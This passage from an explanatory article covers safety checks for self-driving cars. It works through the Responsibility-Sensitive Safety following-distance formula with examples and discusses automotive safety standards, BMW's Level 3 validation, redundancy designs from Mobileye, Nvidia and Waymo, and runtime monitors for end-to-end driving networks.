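Uber used fixed rules to interpret the perception software's output, but such rules can also limit what the car may do. The best-known set of these limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems. They described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

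"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to proving safety by mileage, which would require billions of miles. The paper also argues that recorded data and simulations are poor tests of driving decisions, because other road users react to what the car does. A simulator that accurately predicts crashes for one version of the software may be wrong about the next version if it does something that confuses human drivers. RSS assumes the worst behaviour from other road users within stated limits, rather than predicting their most likely behaviour.

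No rule can prevent every crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS is therefore designed to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash. It expresses five common-sense principles mathematically: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

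The rule for following another car shows how this works. Suppose the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes possible. The follower needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at a rate a. If its speed is v_r, it travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ² in that time and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b and needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop. The leader, travelling at v_f and braking at no more than B, stops in v_f²/2B. The minimum safe distance is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

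d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B.

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the final positions is enough because B is larger than b. Once the leader is the slower car, it stays slower and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the follower may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and it brakes at 4 while the leader brakes at 8. The distance is then

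10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = about 40 metres.

With a response time of one second, it is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The car continually compares the actual gap with this minimum. If the gap is too small, the car must brake at the required rate once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car never hits the one ahead if it starts at a safe distance and always responds this way. Each response ends without a collision and leaves the car either at a safe distance or stopped, so the same argument applies to the next one. The car can do this calculation separately for every vehicle around it and obey the strictest result, which takes little computing.

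Others have checked and extended the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified RSS models for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more about breaking safety down into conditions engineers can check than about how to drive.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof holds regardless of how the planner was trained, but only if the values in the formula are correct. The table shows how the distance changes when one value differs from the base case.

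| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| The response takes 1 s | 56.5 m |
| The leader is travelling at 18 m/s, not 20 | 45 m |
| The leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| The follower can brake at only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| The rule treats the leader as stationary | 65 m |

The table omits the most important condition, which is that the perception software must detect the leader. If it doesn't, the rule has no distance to calculate and permits any speed. RSS limits driving decisions but doesn't correct perception errors, so in Tempe it would also have needed more than the reported classifications. For most of the last six seconds, the software placed Herzberg outside the car's path and either stationary or moving parallel to it.

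The response time includes image processing, so a detector that runs half a second late adds 16 metres to the distance. The available braking changes with tyres, slope and weather. Engineers have to measure both response time and available braking on the real car.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines these changes. Ice may not increase the required following distance if it affects both cars equally. With the other numbers unchanged, two cars that can each brake at only 1 metre per second squared need 31 metres between them. But if the leader has reached dry road and can brake at 8 while the follower is still on ice, the follower needs 206 metres. The paper argues that using the worst case everywhere would produce a car that people are unlikely to want. It proposes dividing the operating domain into small regions, each with its own proven limits. Recognising which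 region the car is in would then be another perception task.

### Standards for learned components in cars

The main road-vehicle standards divide the problem in a similar way. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by an inadequate design even when nothing malfunctions, such as a working camera system missing a pedestrian. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both to machine learning.

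*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) explains why existing safety standards were not enough for BMW's first Level 3 system. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when asked, and BMW's system allows this in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to correct every error they find. But if the car must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, thorough testing will always find violations, and no correction removes them all. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the learned component. Werling and colleagues consider that step unsolved in the standards for Level 3 and above.

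Validation is easier when a driver is watching. A lane-keeping system could cause a fatal crash by jerking the wheel, but a fixed limit on steering force prevents that without any perception. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so one such failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and a road test can demonstrate that rate. Without an attentive driver, the safety check has to recognise dangerous traffic.

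BMW responded by measuring the errors of components separately and combining them in simulation. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the car fails to brake, about 11 times in a million. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops. The estimate is too low if the sensors share some of their misses, as with the railway detector.

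They also found that their statistical methods mostly work the same way for learned and conventional components, although learned ones need extra care, for example to avoid overfitting. This supports the view that the difficulty comes largely from perceiving an open road, and that a hand-written pedestrian detector would need much of the same testing.

### Designs from Mobileye, Nvidia and Waymo

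By late 2026 several large developers had described designs in which something separate checks a learned driver or its perception.

| Company | What does the driving | What checks it | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Perception and a planner limited by RSS | Separate perception systems and the RSS distances | Cameras in one system, radar and lidar in the other |
| Nvidia | An end-to-end network | A parallel conventional system | Cameras, radar and ultrasound in the Mercedes CLA |
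| Waymo | A generative model that proposes paths | A validation layer in the car | Cameras, radar and lidar |

Mobileye separates its sensors most clearly. The company says in *True Redundancy* that it built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, before combining the two systems. It says the probability of missing a critical object is therefore the product of the two systems' separate probabilities. That is true only if the misses are independent.

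A vote cannot settle some decisions, because three systems may propose three different but acceptable paths. Mobileye uses an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which the guardian checks the primary system's plan and switches to the fallback if the plan fails the check. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that every dangerous failure needs at least two faulty parts. An error in the primary system is dangerous only if the guardian misses it or the fallback is also wrong, and a false alarm from the guardian is dangerous only if the fallback is wrong.

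Mobileye's goal is "zero events" caused by driving decisions, meaning no crashes for which the RSS rules would hold the car responsible. This goal follows from the RSS proof, which holds only if its assumptions are true, and is not a measured crash rate. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that a system also needs a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers.

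Nvidia supplies its driving system to carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz. Nvidia says that in the Mercedes CLA, an end-to-end network does the core driving, and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. On its product page, Nvidia describes this second system's perception and planning as "safety-certified". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. Nvidia cites the CLA's top safety score. The car's crash-avoidance features contributed to that score, so it is useful evidence about them, but it does not measure how often the network plans something dangerous or how many of those plans the second system stops.

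Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training a large "teacher" model and transferring its abilities to a smaller "student" that can run in the car. A separate validation layer then verifies the paths that the model proposes. The word "separate" does not specify how much the layer shares with the model. If both use the same list of detected objects, neither will account for an object missing from that list.

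Waymo publishes the most evidence about results, including the crash comparisons and recalls described earlier. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's criteria for deciding when a release is ready. This evidence covers the whole service, including its maps, remote assistants and restrictions, so it does not show how much the validation layer contributes.

A company could test such a layer by counting how often it overrides the learned driving system, how many of those interventions were needed, and how many dangerous plans it let through. Without these figures, a description of two parallel systems is only a claim about their design. The Tempe car's design also included several layers of protection, but Uber had switched one off and delayed another.

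### One network from camera to steering

An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a path or steering commands, with no hand-written steps in between. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known developers that rely heavily on this approach. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* contrasts Tesla's system, which depends mainly on cameras and AI, with Mobileye's parallel sensors.

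The Tempe crash is a good argument for end-to-end learning. The radar and lidar data contained Herzberg's movement, but the software assigned her a category and discarded her earlier positions when the category changed. A network trained on the whole sequence of measurements would not have that rule. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *SafetyNet* that the planning rules needed to match human drivers in difficult traffic become too complex, whereas a learned planner improves when engineers add more examples.

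After the same crash, investigators could find the faulty rule because the car had recorded each classification and prediction, and Uber could then rewrite it. An end-to-end network may have no such step to inspect or correct. Serban argues in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* that fault detection inside such a network is limited to checking whether it is running, and that the range of possible outputs is too large to check the output itself thoroughly. He therefore suggests leaving safety to other components, which could use additional sensors to delay a manoeuvre or choose a different path.

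Mobileye and Waymo both doubt that more data will be enough. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for small improvements. Reducing the rate of a rare error tenfold takes ten times as much data if the rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data, but 10,000 times as much if it falls only with the fourth root of that amount. Their *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) therefore proposes searching for rare failures automatically and fixing them separately. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

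Both companies compete with developers of end-to-end systems, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The dispute is also narrower than it sounds, because Nvidia and Waymo use learned models to produce the driving plan, then apply separate checks to it.

### What a separate check can and cannot add

Fixed checks can be useful even if they are simpler than the network. A short rule that rejects plans with too small a gap limits the car's behaviour even in situations that nobody tested. Engineers can verify the rule once and keep it when they retrain the network. Borg and colleagues recommended such "safety cages" for cars in their 2018 review.

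SafetyNet gives one of the few measured results. Vitelli and colleagues trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a simple rule-based layer that checked its decisions. The layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent compared with the planner alone, and the combined system drove a real car in central San Francisco. But if a planner alone crashed once every 1,000 miles, the same reduction would still leave one crash every 20,000 miles, which is far too many for a driverless car.

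Fixed checks can also make driving worse. The RSS example requires a 40-metre gap at 20 metres per second, which is two seconds of travel. A planner trained on drivers who leave 25 metres will repeatedly produce gaps that are too short under the rule, and the car will have to brake whenever another car merges into the larger gap. An engineer can reduce the minimum to about 25 metres by assuming that the car ahead never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared. But if it brakes at 8, the following car will hit it at about 39 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. Engineers and regulators cannot choose between these two settings by proof, because the choice depends on how hard other cars brake and how much needless braking people will accept.

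*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several ways of arranging the checks. If one additional perception system can trigger the fallback, its false detections cause unnecessary interventions, a problem that TaxiNet's monitors also had to manage. If the planner also receives that system's detections, there are fewer sudden takeovers, but the car drives more cautiously all the time. Sharing detections also risks making the development of the two systems interdependent, which makes them more likely to make the same errors.

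Serban doubts that truly different perception systems are possible for some tasks, because only neural networks recognise objects well enough and similar networks have similar weaknesses. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which several learned perception models run side by side and a voter excludes any that become inconsistent with the others. If the learned models as a group cannot be trusted, the car switches to perception software that uses no AI. It may recognise far fewer kinds of object, but it may be good enough for the car to find free space and stop.

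A runtime check must therefore perceive well enough to avoid false alarms, yet remain simple enough to verify. *Certified Control* argues that an ordinary runtime monitor cannot do both for a self-driving car. It proposes that the main system supply evidence that each planned action is safe, such as selected lidar measurements of the road ahead. A small program checks this evidence and brakes the car if the evidence is insufficient. Checking evidence is much easier than finding it, so engineers do not have to verify the complex perception software. Tests so far have covered obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a small racing car. The method still cannot protect against obstacles that the sensors do not register.
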